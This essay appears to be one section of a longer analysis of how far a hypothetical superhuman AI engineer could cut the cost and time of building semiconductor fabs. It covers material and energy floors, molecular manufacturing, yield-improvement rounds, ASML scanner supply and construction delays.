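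More than 20 years before Verlinden wrote, researchers had made 25% efficient PERC solar cells using photolithography, which is precise but costly. Factories instead used coarser methods such as screen printing and accepted a somewhat less efficient cell. A fab builder could do the same only with a chip design that tolerated much larger errors, or a process that corrected them.

### What a better engineer could add

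These histories show that people can cut the capital cost of some whole factories severalfold within a decade, but they don't set a limit on how fast a superhuman engineer could do it. Companies had to fund each round of improvement with profits from the last round or by borrowing. Powell and colleagues calculated that a typical solar manufacturer could sustain growth of only 19% a year at 2015 costs. Reaching 51% with the same profit margin would have required about three quarters less capital spending per dollar of sales.

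The PERC cell also suggests that much of the delay came after engineers had the idea. They knew for decades what a better cell looked like, but they needed a cheap way to make it and a market large enough for suppliers to develop the machines. A superhuman engineer might find the cheap method much sooner. It would have more trouble replacing the hundreds of small improvements that Verlinden describes, since many of them probably came from watching real machines run.

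However, solar is a favorable example, because people study it for its exceptional fall in costs. Even there, the whole factory became only about five times cheaper, half the factor needed to make a fab ten times cheaper. No factory in these cases became anywhere near a hundred times cheaper. Such a fall may still be possible, but a forecast that relies on one needs a specific design or physical argument, because there is no historical example to support it.

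A better designer might beat the historical pace by the widest margin when eliminating production steps. Powell and colleagues cite glassmaking, where it took 80 years to combine many separate operations into the float process, in which molten glass spreads out flat on a bath of liquid tin. They also cite Gillette, which tripled the speed of its razor production by replacing stop-and-start machines with ones that move continuously. An engineer who could work out the final process in advance might skip most of the machines in between, but would still have to build and test the first machine that used it.

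## Material and energy floors, and building with molecules

Better design and more experience can cut a fab's cost only as far as the resource floor, the cost of its materials and energy. For a fab of today's size and weight, the floor is probably between 1% and 5% of the price. That floor allows a tenfold reduction in capital cost, but probably not a hundredfold one unless the builder uses much less material.

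### The materials in a fab

Intel's list of what goes into a typical fab includes concrete, steel and 9 million metres of cable. Semiconductor Digest gives nearly the same amounts in other units, so the two lists probably share a source. Semiconductor Digest also lists 2,000 production machines, each with about 50 connections to pipes and other services.

The table uses commodity prices for these materials. All the prices are rough assumptions, and so are the quantities in the last four rows before the total.

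| Material | Quantity | Assumed price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 600,000 m³ | $150 per m³ | $90 million |
| Steel in the structure | 110,000 tonnes | $900 per tonne | $99 million |
| Copper in cables | 4,500 tonnes | $12,000 per tonne | $54 million |
| Pipes, ducts and tanks | 10,000 tonnes | $4,000 per tonne | $40 million |
| Metal in machines and utility equipment | 30,000 tonnes | $6,000 per tonne | $180 million |
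| Special glass | 30 tonnes | $1 million per tonne | $30 million |
| Total | | | $493 million |

The copper figure assumes half a kilogram per metre of cable. The machine figure assumes 2,000 ordinary machines of 5 tonnes each, 30 lithography machines of 180 tonnes and 1,500 pieces of utility equipment of 10 tonnes. Five tonnes is probably high for an ordinary machine, since ENR reports that the 1,300 machines in Intel's Fab 42 in Arizona weigh up to about that much.

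The total is 1.8% of the $28 billion price of a 2 nm fab, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. Fab 42 contains 15% as much concrete as Intel's typical fab and about a third as much structural steel. With those quantities, and with reinforcing steel cut in proportion to the concrete, the materials would cost about $340 million. But Intel's list describes a fab that costs about $10 billion. If a $28 billion fab needed 2.8 times as much of everything, its materials would cost $1.4 billion, or 5% of the price.

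Energy use gives a rough check on these figures. *A Hybrid Life Cycle Inventory of Nano-Scale Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Krishnan, Boyd and colleagues, 2008) uses US data on what industries buy from each other to estimate the energy used to make chipmaking equipment, including the energy suppliers use. The estimate is about 7 megajoules per dollar of equipment, in 1997 dollars. At an assumed $10 per gigajoule, that energy would have cost 7% of the equipment's price. The dollar has since lost about half its value, so the same energy would cost about 3.5% of the price today, or roughly $800 million for the machines in a 2 nm fab.

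That is probably too high for a floor, because the method assigns more energy to more expensive machines, even if the extra price is profit. Commodity prices also overstate the floor somewhat, since they include the wages and profits of mines and steelworks. A builder that owned automated mines might get its steel for less.

### What purity adds

Some parts of a fab can't be made of ordinary steel and glass. Many chipmaking chemicals must contain no more than one part per billion of metal, and the pipes and chambers that carry them must not contaminate them.

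Krishnan and colleagues put the price of such chemicals at $10 to $100 per kilogram, compared with about $1 for bulk chemicals. Energy seems to account for little of the difference. Making industrial-grade hydrogen peroxide takes 6.7 MJ per kilogram, and purifying it to less than 0.1 parts per billion of metal takes another 1.5 MJ, which would cost less than two cents. The rest of the difference must come from factors such as equipment, testing, small volumes and profit, which a better engineer might be able to reduce.

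Silicon takes much more energy. Turning quartz into a kilogram of finished wafers uses 2,127 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity, which at 7 cents per kWh comes to about $19 per 300 mm wafer. But wafers and chemicals are running costs, so purity raises the capital cost mainly through purification plants and the parts that touch the wafer or its chemicals. If a tenth of the 40,000 tonnes of metal in the machines, pipes and ducts had to be exceptionally pure or clean, at $100 per kilogram, that would add about $400 million and bring the floor to around $900 million, or 3% of the fab's price.

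A builder can also purify a smaller space. Krishnan, Williams and Boyd (2008), in *Case studies in energy use to realize ultra-high purities in semiconductor manufacturing*, found that stricter standards for water and gases greatly increased energy use. But clean rooms used less energy per area of wafer after the industry moved from 200 mm to 300 mm wafers, because the wafers were larger and small sealed enclosures helped keep them clean.

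If materials cost at least $900 million, a tenfold reduction in the fab's cost would leave $1.9 billion for everything else. A hundredfold reduction would bring the total to $280 million, less than the lowest estimate of what the materials cost.

### Why chipmaking uses so much energy

Besides the energy it takes to build, a fab uses a great deal of energy for the small amount of material it processes. In 2009 Timothy Gutowski of MIT and colleagues published a comparison of 20 manufacturing processes, from iron casting to chipmaking. MIT News' *Manufacturing inefficiency* reports that the newer processes used a thousand to a million times as much energy per pound of output as the traditional ones. The comparison left out the energy for making the input materials and cleaning the air, so the full figures for chipmaking would be higher.

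Gutowski and Sekulic (2011), in *Thermodynamic Analysis of Resources Used in Manufacturing Processes*, extended the comparison to 26 processes and explained most of the range with a simple formula:

energy per kilogram = *P*₀ ÷ *m* + *k*

Here *P*₀ is the power a machine draws to stay ready, *m* is the mass it processes per second and *k* is the energy the process itself needs per kilogram. Many machines draw between 5 and 50 kilowatts, but their processing rates differ by ten orders of magnitude. A machine that draws 20 kilowatts uses 7.2 MJ per kilogram if it processes 10 kilograms an hour, and 72,000 MJ per kilogram if it processes one gram an hour. Chipmaking is near the top of the range in energy use per kilogram, mainly because it adds and removes material very slowly.

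To see how much of this energy is waste, engineers compare it with the minimum work, the least that the laws of thermodynamics allow for a given change in a material. For heating and melting a metal, the minimum per kilogram is

*w* = *c* × [*T* − *T*₀ − *T*₀ ln(*T*/*T*₀)] + *h* × (1 − *T*₀/*T*)

where *c* is the metal's heat capacity, *h* is the heat that melts it, *T* is its melting point and *T*₀ is the temperature of the surroundings, both measured from absolute zero. For iron this comes to 0.9 MJ. Real electric furnaces use 2.1 to 3.6 MJ, so they are 25% to 43% efficient. The rest escapes through the walls and the water-cooled coils, and some furnaces waste more because foundries keep them hot over the weekend.

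Etching looks far worse. In one process that Gutowski and Sekulic analysed, a machine used 5.6 million joules to remove 0.067 grams of silicon dioxide. That material contained about 9 joules of chemical energy that could in theory be recovered, so by this measure the process was less than 0.0002% efficient. Depositing a film of the same material was about 0.0004% efficient, and the chamber-cleaning gases alone contained 10,000 times as much usable energy as the film.

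Better insulation alone wouldn't close most of that gap. The calculation treats the silicon dioxide as a bulk material and leaves out the value of removing it from exactly the right places, which is the purpose of etching. The machine also has to maintain a vacuum and an even plasma across the wafer. And a process reaches its thermodynamic minimum only if it runs infinitely slowly, but a fab has to process wafers at a practical speed.

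Some of the waste is avoidable, but the savings would be small. At 7 cents per kWh, the electricity for that etching step costs 11 cents. Carbon nanotubes are among the most energy-intensive materials ever made, yet Gutowski and Sekulic put the electricity for making them at 70 cents a gram, when they sold for about $300 a gram. Slow processing matters much more to capital cost than energy does. A machine that removes a fraction of a gram at a time does very little work for its price, so a process that ran ten times faster with the same accuracy would need far fewer machines for the same output.

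### When the cost of fuel takes over

Coal power shows how raw materials can stop a long fall in costs. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) splits the cost of American coal power since 1882 into fuel, construction and maintenance. Between 1902 and 1970 the cost per kWh fell by 90%. More than half of the fall came from turning more of the coal's energy into electricity, and another quarter from running the plants for more of the year.

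The earliest plants turned less than 3% of the coal's energy into electricity. By the 1960s the average was 32% to 34%, where it stayed for decades. Once efficiency stopped rising, fuel costs depended mostly on the price of coal, which fluctuated but showed no long-term trend over 130 years. Construction costs doubled between 1970 and 1987, partly because of new pollution controls.

Fuel and capital now each make up a little under half the cost of coal power, so even free power stations wouldn't quite halve it. Raising efficiency from 33% to 43% would cut the fuel cost by only 23%. McNerney and colleagues conclude that the price of coal sets a fluctuating floor on the price of the electricity.

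Fabs are much further from their floor. Suppose materials are 3% of a fab's cost and never get cheaper, while everything else falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative output. A tenfold cost reduction would take 3,500 times the initial cumulative output, compared with 1,300 times if material costs fell at the same rate as the rest. The total cost could never fall more than 33-fold.

But a fab's output doesn't depend directly on its weight, the way a coal plant's output depends on how much coal it burns. Making every machine half as long, wide and tall would cut the metal needed to an eighth. The most ambitious version of this idea shrinks the machinery to the size of molecules.

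### Drexler's molecular factories

Atomically precise manufacturing, as people now call it, would build objects by controlling where each chemical reaction happens. The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* and worked it out in detail in *Nanosystems* (1992).

In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid or gas and react when they happen to meet in the right way. In Drexler's proposal, a tiny arm or conveyor would carry a reactive group of atoms on its tip and press it against a chosen spot on the product. The group would bond there and let go of the tip, which would then pick up another. All of this would happen in a vacuum so that stray molecules couldn't react with the tip. Other machines would join the finished pieces into larger blocks, and those into still larger ones, until the product was big enough to use.

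Heat is an obvious problem, because it makes everything at this scale shake. The typical error in an arm's position is

*σ* = √(*k*ᵦ*T* ÷ *s*)

where *k*ᵦ is Boltzmann's constant, *T* is the temperature and *s* is the arm's stiffness. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre has an error of 0.02 nm, about an eighth of the length of a bond between carbon atoms in diamond. If a reaction goes wrong whenever the tip is more than 0.1 nm off in one direction, about one in a million will fail. Doubling the stiffness reduces this to about four in a trillion. This is why Drexler's designs use stiff, diamond-like materials.

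The economic argument is that small machinery works faster, so it can process far more material relative to its own weight. If two arms move their tips at the same speed, an arm that is a million times shorter completes its movements a million times as often. Drexler described a system weighing about a kilogram that could make a kilogram of products from simple chemicals in roughly an hour. The products would cost little more than those chemicals, perhaps a dollar a kilogram or less.

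A kilogram of carbon contains 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. If each arm placed a million atoms a second, making a kilogram in an hour would take 1.4 × 10¹⁶ arms. Drexler's arm has about four million atoms, so together they would weigh only about a gram. But nobody could build that many one by one, so the arms would have to build each other. Going from one arm to 1.4 × 10¹⁶ takes about 54 doublings.

The implied saving for chips is very large. If the patterned layers on a wafer are 10 micrometres thick in total, they weigh about 2 grams. A fab with 50,000 wafer starts a month then produces a little over 100 kilograms of patterned layers a month, or about 150 grams an hour. A molecular factory that could make circuits at the speed Drexler described would need only about 150 grams of machinery to match that output, so almost all of its capital cost would be first-copy cost.

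### The objections

Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, made the best-known attack on the idea. In a 2001 *Scientific American* article, he argued that a chemical reaction involves many neighbouring atoms, so a machine would need many tiny fingers to control them all. He said the fingers would be too fat to fit, because they are also made of atoms, and would be too sticky to let go of what they held.

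Drexler replied that the designs have no such fingers. A tip holds one reactive group, and the chemical bonds around it keep the other atoms in place. Ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins in cells, assemble complicated molecules without gripping every atom.

Drexler and Smalley continued the argument in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme or ribosome could do precise chemistry, but pointed out that these work in water and doubted that they could make things like steel or silicon crystals. Smalley said that without something like an enzyme, pushing two molecules together wouldn't make them react in the intended way. Drexler answered that mechanical positioning didn't require enzymes or water.

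Microscope tips have since picked up single atoms and put them down again, so Smalley's objection about fingers doesn't show that the idea is impossible. The objection about reactions is harder to dismiss. A factory would need a reliable tip for every kind of bond it makes, a way to reload each tip, and a way to detect mistakes. A calculation for one reaction doesn't show that thousands of reactions will work together.

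Later critics focused on these practical problems. The physicist Richard Jones argued in *Soft Machines* (2004) that designs with rigid gears and bearings don't account for how strongly surfaces stick together and how much everything shakes at this scale. Cells use floppy machines that exploit the shaking. Jones also doubted that the surfaces of very small diamond parts would keep their designed shapes. Drexler's supporters reply that stiff parts can keep the shaking within limits, and that cells evolved in water and so don't show what other kinds of machines can do. Both arguments seem reasonable, and only experiments can settle how well such parts would work.

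Purity becomes a problem again, because one wrong molecule in the supply could block a tip or jam a bearing. The factory would have to filter its raw materials extremely well or have enough spare machinery to work around the damage.

The US National Research Council assessed molecular manufacturing in its 2006 report *A Matter of Size*. The committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict what range of reactions such systems would achieve, or their error rates, speed and energy efficiency. It also couldn't identify the best route to building them. It didn't declare molecular manufacturing impossible, however, and recommended funding researchers who could test the theory with experiments.

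### What laboratories have done

Researchers can place single atoms, though very slowly. In 1990 Donald Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the company's initials. The atoms only rested on a very cold metal surface, so this wasn't yet building with strong chemical bonds.

A group at Osaka University came closer to Drexler's proposal in 2003, when it removed a silicon atom from a surface and put another in its place using only mechanical force. In 2008 members of the same group swapped silicon and tin atoms at room temperature to write the letters "Si" with 12 atoms. This took about an hour and a half, or 7.5 minutes per atom. A tip that placed a million atoms a second would be 450 million times as fast.

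Microscope tips can also remove selected hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface, leaving reactive spots where other atoms can attach. In 2012 a team led by the University of New South Wales used this method to make a transistor from a single phosphorus atom. The method may be useful for quantum computers, which need a small number of very accurate parts. It doesn't make the wires and insulators of an ordinary chip, and a single tip is far too slow for mass production.

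In 2013 David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester made a molecular machine that operates in liquid. Its ring-shaped molecule moved along a track, picked up three amino acids and joined them in order. About 10¹⁸ copies worked at the same time, but each took around 12 hours to add an amino acid, while a ribosome adds up to 20 a second.

As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have combined these abilities in a machine that builds complex parts, let alone a copy of itself. A superhuman designer could probably test far more tips and reactions in simulation than human researchers have. Chemistry is also better suited to simulation than plasma etching is, because computers can solve the equations for a few dozen atoms fairly accurately. But the designer would still need to build the first tips with today's slow microscopes and find out what the simulations missed.

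### What cells prove

Living cells are the best evidence that molecular machinery can be cheap. In good conditions, the bacterium *E. coli* copies itself in about 20 minutes from sugar and simple salts. At that rate, one cell with enough food and oxygen would become about 18 kilograms of bacteria after 54 doublings, or 18 hours. So no law of physics prevents a factory from making all its own parts from common chemicals, at close to the cost of materials and energy.

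But cells don't show that such a factory could make chips. They make soft, wet structures from a small set of building blocks, and have evolved to survive mistakes. A ribosome inserts roughly one wrong amino acid in every few thousand. Even at one error in 10,000, a chip with a billion features would have 100,000 defects. Cells copy DNA far more accurately, with about one error in a billion letters or fewer, but they rely on several rounds of checking and repair.

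Cells are also cheapest when the buyer wants the whole organism. Farmers can sell corn for around $0.20 a kilogram. Drug companies use cells to make antibodies, which typically cost tens of dollars a gram or more to produce, partly because the companies have to separate one protein from everything else in the tank and prove that it is pure. Per kilogram, that is at least 50,000 times the price of corn, even though cells assemble the molecules in both cases.

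The human brain shows that cells can grow a powerful computer that runs on about 20 watts. However, its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while transistors switch billions of times, and nobody knows how to grow a brain to a chosen design. An AI might eventually learn to grow computing hardware, perhaps in the bacteria-like machines that Cotra imagines. Evolution took billions of years to develop cells, and the first-copy cost for an AI to develop something comparable is unknown.

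## How long physical trials, machines and buildings take

Building the first copy takes time as well as money. An AI may redesign a process in minutes, but a wafer still takes weeks to pass through the fab, and the machines and the building take months or years. Physics and chemistry cause some of these delays. Others arise because today's owners let wafers wait in order to keep expensive machines busy, and a builder in a hurry could accept more idle machine time to finish wafers sooner.

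### Twelve weeks in the fab

In 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, said a wafer takes about 12 weeks to make on average, and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced chips. Wafers spend much of that time in queues. Suppose a wafer needs four weeks of processing and waits for the other eight. Kingman's formula then gives a rough estimate of what it would cost to move wafers through the fab faster. The table assumes that machines are busy 85% of the time today and make up 80% of the fab's price, and that the building stays the same size.

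| Share of time machines are busy | Time in the fab | Capital cost per wafer start |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 31 weeks | 8% lower |
| 85% | 12 weeks | Today's |
| 70% | 7.3 weeks | 17% higher |
| 50% | 5.4 weeks | 56% higher |

So an owner can go faster by buying spare machines. Few would want to at today's prices, but if machines became ten times cheaper, leaving half of them idle would cost much less.

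Even the four weeks of processing include some waiting. Wafers travel in batches of 25, and many machines treat them one at a time. If a wafer takes two minutes, each one spends 48 of the batch's 50 minutes waiting for the others. A batch of five would finish in ten minutes. But furnaces that heat a hundred wafers together for hours would gain nothing from smaller batches, and the transport system would have to make five times as many trips.

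Long cycle times also make mistakes more expensive. A fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month and takes 12 weeks to finish them holds about 138,000 unfinished wafers. A fault that goes unnoticed for four weeks can spoil 46,000 of them.

### Rounds that must follow one another

A new process rarely works well the first time. Engineers send wafers through, look for the causes of the failures, change something and try again. The time this takes follows a simple rule:

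calendar time = number of rounds that must follow one another × length of a round

Six three-month rounds take 18 months, however many wafers run in parallel.

Testing fixes on parallel wafers can still reduce the number of rounds. If each proposed fix has a 10% chance of working, a fab that tries one per round needs ten rounds on average. If it tries 20 independent fixes at once, each round has an 88% chance of success, and the average falls to 1.1 rounds. But this works only if engineers know which problem they are trying to fix. A short circuit in an early layer can hide a fault in a later one, and then engineers can't start on the second fault until they have dealt with the first.

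A standard model of yield shows how the rounds add up. If defects fall at random on the wafer, the share of chips without any is

yield = *e*^(−*D* × *A*)

where *D* is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre and *A* is the chip's area. A chip of 1 cm² with a *D* of 1.5 has a yield of 22%. If each round removes 30% of the remaining defects, the yield reaches 84% after six rounds. An engineer who could remove half of them each time would get to 83% in three.

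An engineer who deploys AI models in a Samsung fab in the United States says leading-edge fabs have historically needed one to two years to raise their yields. The rule gives about the same time for six rounds at the cycle times of advanced chips.

### Shorter rounds, and fewer

Faster thinking alone does little to shorten a round. If a wafer spends 12 weeks in the fab and engineers then take a week to test it and decide what to change, an AI that does the engineers' work ten times faster cuts the round from 13 weeks to 12.1. Larger reductions require less time in the fab. Each row of the table adds a change to the ones above it.

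| Change | Total time |
|---|---|
| Six ordinary rounds | 78 weeks |
| Testing and analysis ten times faster | 73 weeks |
| Test wafers never wait for a machine | 25 weeks |
| Three of the six rounds cover only a quarter of the steps | 16 weeks |
| Three rounds instead of six, two of them partial | 6 weeks |

The numbers are illustrative, but fabs already use most of these methods. They give a few urgent batches priority at every machine, and limit the number because each one delays the rest. A fab built for development could treat every test wafer as urgent.

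Partial runs send a wafer through only the steps that matter to an experiment. Fabs can also stop ordinary wafers partway and store them, so that an experiment on the last quarter of the process doesn't have to repeat the first three quarters. A partial run is useful only if engineers can measure the result without finishing the chip, which makes better measurement valuable. Partial runs also miss some interactions between steps. The Samsung engineer warns that a change at step 50 might cause defects at step 350, so at least the last round has to cover the whole process.

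The last row depends on the biggest assumption, that a superhuman engineer could halve the number of rounds, and nobody knows whether it could. If it could, and the fab were organised around fast trials, raising the yield might take a couple of months instead of 18.

### More ideas than experiments

Scientists outside chipmaking have already seen trials become the slow part of research. For *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk.

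Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% of surveyed scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. The researchers recruited them through online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented. A growing backlog of experiments doesn't mean that research has slowed. A laboratory that runs as many experiments as before, but picks them from a longer list of good ideas, should learn more from each one.

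*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that AI systems should choose which candidates to test by their plausibility, their cost and how much a result would reduce uncertainty. If each round of trials has a 40% chance of including the right fix, a fab needs 2.5 rounds on average. Raising that chance to 80% through better choices would cut the average to 1.25.

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that fields will speed up at different rates, depending on how far they can remove the bottleneck in checking results. Theoretical fields may gain most at first, since a computer can check a formal proof. Fabs fall in between because they measure wafers constantly and automatically, but each full test of a process takes months.

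### Waiting for the scanner

Chipmakers also have to wait for their machines. The Samsung engineer estimates that an EUV scanner arrives 12 to 18 months after the order. Assembly takes four to five months, or seven to nine with installation at the fab. The rest of the time is largely spent waiting, as is most of a wafer's time in the fab. Customers wait for ASML, and ASML waits for parts such as mirrors.

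Scanner deliveries sometimes have to wait until the fab is ready. Early in 2026, ASML expected to ship more machines in the second half of the year, as customers finished their clean rooms, according to Futurum Group's *ASML Q4 FY 2025 Earnings*. The company also said that stocking parts with long delivery times helped it respond faster. By October, ASML's own supply had become the constraint. Its chief executive said that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026).

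An AI that designed its own scanner would wait longer, because it would first have to build and test prototypes. If a mirror takes six months to make and the builder needs four attempts, each based on the last, the mirrors alone take two years.

### The building

Building a chip fab takes about 20 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States, including permits and design. TSMC began construction in Arizona in April 2021 and started volume production about three and a half years later, in the last quarter of 2024. In Kumamoto, Japan, it began construction in April 2022 and opened the plant in February 2024. Volume production started ten months after the opening, in December, even though TSMC had used the plant's processes for years.

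The Samsung engineer thinks AI could save three to six months of construction through better planning, and points out that concrete takes about a month to reach full strength. But builders carry on long before then, and they can use steel frames or panels cast elsewhere. Road crews already use cements that harden within hours. The order of the work probably causes more delay than curing, because a crew can't install a machine until the floor, power and pipes beneath it are ready. A builder could assemble whole sections off site while others prepare the ground, but would have to finalise the design earlier.

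### Six weeks in an oven

The last delay is the reliability test. Chips should work for years, so manufacturers run them hot to age them faster. A common test from the standards body JEDEC runs chips at 125°C for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Typically, all 231 chips taken from three batches have to survive, which lets the maker be 90% confident that fewer than 1% of chips would fail the test.

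For many kinds of wear, the speed-up is

speed-up = exp[(*E* ÷ *k*ᵦ) × (1/*T*₁ − 1/*T*₂)]

where *E* is the energy needed to start the damaging reaction, *k*ᵦ is Boltzmann's constant, *T*₁ is the chip's normal temperature and *T*₂ is the test temperature, both measured from absolute zero. With an *E* of 0.7 electronvolts and a normal temperature of 55°C, chips age 78 times as fast at 125°C, so 1,000 hours stand for almost nine years. At 150°C the same ageing takes only 12 or 13 days.

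But a hotter test may cause damage that would never occur in normal use. The result also depends heavily on *E*. For a kind of wear with an *E* of 0.3 electronvolts, the six-week test covers only nine months of use. An AI with a better theory of how chips wear out could design shorter tests and trust them more. A builder that made chips only for itself could also install them straight away and replace the ones that failed, though this would be risky if a hidden flaw affected all of them.

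### An engineer's case for slow growth

The Samsung engineer has used these delays to argue that an AI that could do all office work at ten times human speed wouldn't speed up chipmaking much. The AI could analyse defects, plan construction and train technicians far more quickly, but ASML would still need time to make scanners, fabs would still need rounds of test wafers, and chemical reactions would take as long as before.

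The engineer concludes that even capable humanoid robots would raise the growth rate of chip output by only 20% to 30% over the next two to three years. For advanced chips, the rate would go from 14% a year to between 16.8% and 18.2%. Fabs already move and process wafers automatically, so robots would mainly help with maintenance.

These percentages apply to the growth rate of output. After three years, the world would be making only 8% to 11% more advanced chips than otherwise. In its *Annual Report 2025*, ASML expects the industry to add capacity for 780,000 wafer starts a month each year until 2030, counting all kinds of chips. Raising that by 20% to 30% would mean building three to five more fabs a year, each with capacity for 50,000 wafer starts a month.

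The engineer is 70% to 80% confident in the analysis of the bottlenecks but calls the growth figure a guess. The argument also depends on ASML's output of EUV scanners, which it gives as about 65 a quarter in some places and 65 a year in others. Only the yearly figure is right. ASML's 2025 sales included 48 EUV machines, 44 of them NXE and four of the newer high-NA type, compared with 44 in total the year before. ASML (2026) then put its capacity for NXE-type machines at around 65 for 2026. The difference matters because the engineer would reconsider if AI helped ASML go from 65 to more than 200 machines a year within two years, and 65 a quarter would already be 260 a year.

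### What the argument takes for granted

The imagined AI is a grade A builder. It works faster than people but doesn't design better machines, so it buys current scanners from the current supplier. The conclusion seems reasonable for such a builder over such a short period, because a fab that starts production in three years has probably already broken ground, and its owner has ordered many of the machines.

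Over ten years, a builder would have time to develop different machines and several generations of fabs. The engineer accepts that ASML's limits would become irrelevant with a new way to print patterns, if others could quickly manufacture the machines for it, or with a simulator accurate enough to predict yield without test wafers. The engineer doesn't see a plausible path to either, and nobody has demonstrated one, but a superhuman engineer would be looking for advances like these.

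ASML's plans are good evidence against the claim that its output is hard to raise. The company intends to add 30% to its capacity for NXE-type machines in 2027 and is investigating another 30% for 2028. That would take it from 44 machines in 2025 to about 110 in 2028, without superhuman engineers. According to *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* (Hsiao, 2026), the company can do this without building new clean rooms, though it also started work on a second large campus in September.

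ASML can also add capacity by upgrading scanners already installed at customers' sites. In 2025 it did so many of these upgrades that a substantial part of its EUV revenue shifted from new systems to services. An AI that found more such upgrades could raise output within months, because the machines and buildings already exist.

The engineer's growth figures are based on wafer capacity, so they also leave out any gain from higher yields, which could be large at a new node.

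Still, ASML's recent history also supports the engineer. Customers have plenty of money and want more scanners than they can get, yet even if output grew 30% a year, ASML wouldn't pass 200 machines a year until 2031. By July, customers had booked nearly all its EUV capacity through 2027, according to a report carried by Euronext, and ASML's plans allow for Terafab's orders. A builder that depends on ASML has to wait behind these customers or outbid one of them.

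### How fast robot factories could start up

Robots are easier to make than scanners, but scaling up their production would still take time. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, consider what would happen if robots suddenly became useful enough to replace manual workers. They estimate that, with unlimited spending, new factories would take six to nine months to come online in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing car plant in the United States could take six to ten months.

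Most parts wouldn't limit production of humanoid robots. For example, the world makes about 7 billion cameras a year, and a million robots would need less than 0.1% of them. The main exception is precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The model robot in the estimate needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million a year, so they alone would limit output to about 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times what manufacturers made in 2025.

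Denain and Rivière expect the limit to rise and think a 10- to 30-fold increase in reducer output by 2030 is plausible if demand surges. Production of EUV mirrors would probably be much harder to expand, because the mirrors need accuracy in picometres, while reducers need accuracy in micrometres and can be made without clean rooms. But in both cases, a shortage of one precise component can limit how many machines are built, even when the other parts are plentiful.

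The researchers also looked at past emergencies. During the Second World War, the yearly growth factor of American fighter plane production rose from 1.25 to 2.8. In the most comparable cases, a surge in demand multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. If the lower multiplier applied to ASML's planned growth of 30%, its output would grow by 82% a year, from 65 machines to about 215 in two years, which would meet the Samsung engineer's test. But ASML's plan is already a response to a surge in demand, so applying the multiplier to it probably counts the same effect twice.

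The American synthetic rubber industry may be a better comparison for a new kind of fab, because it started from almost nothing. It grew more than fourfold a year, but took four years to build even with wartime urgency and huge government funding.

Denain and Rivière assume that human engineers and managers run everything, and they mostly leave out robots that build other robots. The delays they give are therefore a guide to what a well-funded grade A builder would face at the start, and a better designer might shorten them.

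### What delay adds to the bill

Delay turns into capital cost because the owner has paid for a fab long before it earns anything. If spending is even during construction and the fab sells little until its yield is high, the interest is roughly

interest = *C* × *r* × (*B*/2 + *R*)

where *C* is the capital cost, *r* is the yearly interest rate, *B* is the construction time in years and *R* is the time needed to raise the yield. For a $28 billion fab at 8%, with three years of construction and 18 months of yield improvement, this comes to $6.7 billion. Cutting construction to 18 months and yield improvement to six would reduce it to $2.8 billion. The saving of $3.9 billion is worth 14% of the fab's price. In practice it would be somewhat smaller, because owners pay for many machines late in construction and can sell some chips while yields are still low.

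The saving would be much larger in an economy that grew as fast as Binder's. If other investments doubled in value every year, money tied up in a fab for an average of three years could have grown eightfold elsewhere, compared with 2.4-fold over 15 months. The faster fab, which ties up money for only 15 months, could therefore cost three times as much to build and still be the better investment.

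Idle machines are expensive too. Spread over five years, the $22.4 billion of machines in a 2 nm fab cost about $373 million a month. If the first EUV scanner arrives three months after everything else is ready, $1.1 billion is wasted. If only the last of seven scanners is that late, the fab can run at six sevenths of capacity and the loss is about $160 million, more than half the price of an NXE scanner. heise online's *Lithography systems* puts the price of a high-NA scanner at around €350 million. Over the same five years, that is about €190,000 for each day it stands unused.

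Because of these losses, buyers pay extra for speed, and a supplier with a long queue can charge more. In July, ASML's executives signalled that they had room to raise prices, according to Hsiao, and the company reportedly planned increases despite resistance from TSMC.

Speeding up construction doesn't always save money. Construction labour for a large fab costs around $2 billion, so paying workers 50% more for nights and weekends would add $1 billion. If that finished the building six months sooner, it would save about $560 million in interest at 8%. The owner would gain only if having the chips earlier was worth more than the remaining $440 million. Robots that worked around the clock without overtime pay would remove most of this premium, but they wouldn't speed up the delivery of a late scanner.

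## Estimating costs for a superintelligent builder

An established chipmaker pays $28 billion for a 2 nm fab when it buys from suppliers that already have their own factories, designs and skilled staff. A better engineer with access to those suppliers could probably pay less, but an AI without access to them would have to pay for a lot that the $28 billion doesn't cover.

### What a better engineer could avoid paying

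In theory, the suppliers' margin is the easiest cost to remove. If ASML's accounts are typical, a builder that owned every equipment maker could get the fab for about 57% of its present price. Wages also add to the price at every stage of the supply chain. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* (Binder, 2026) estimates that robots and computers could replace a worker for about 8% of the present wage.

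Binder also looks for costs that exist only because people work in factories. He removes offices and takes 10% off the cost of industrial buildings, which would no longer need bathrooms, locker rooms or parking. Binder is more confident in this saving than in the others, but it is small for a fab. Ten percent of a $5.6 billion building is $560 million, or 2% of the fab's total cost.

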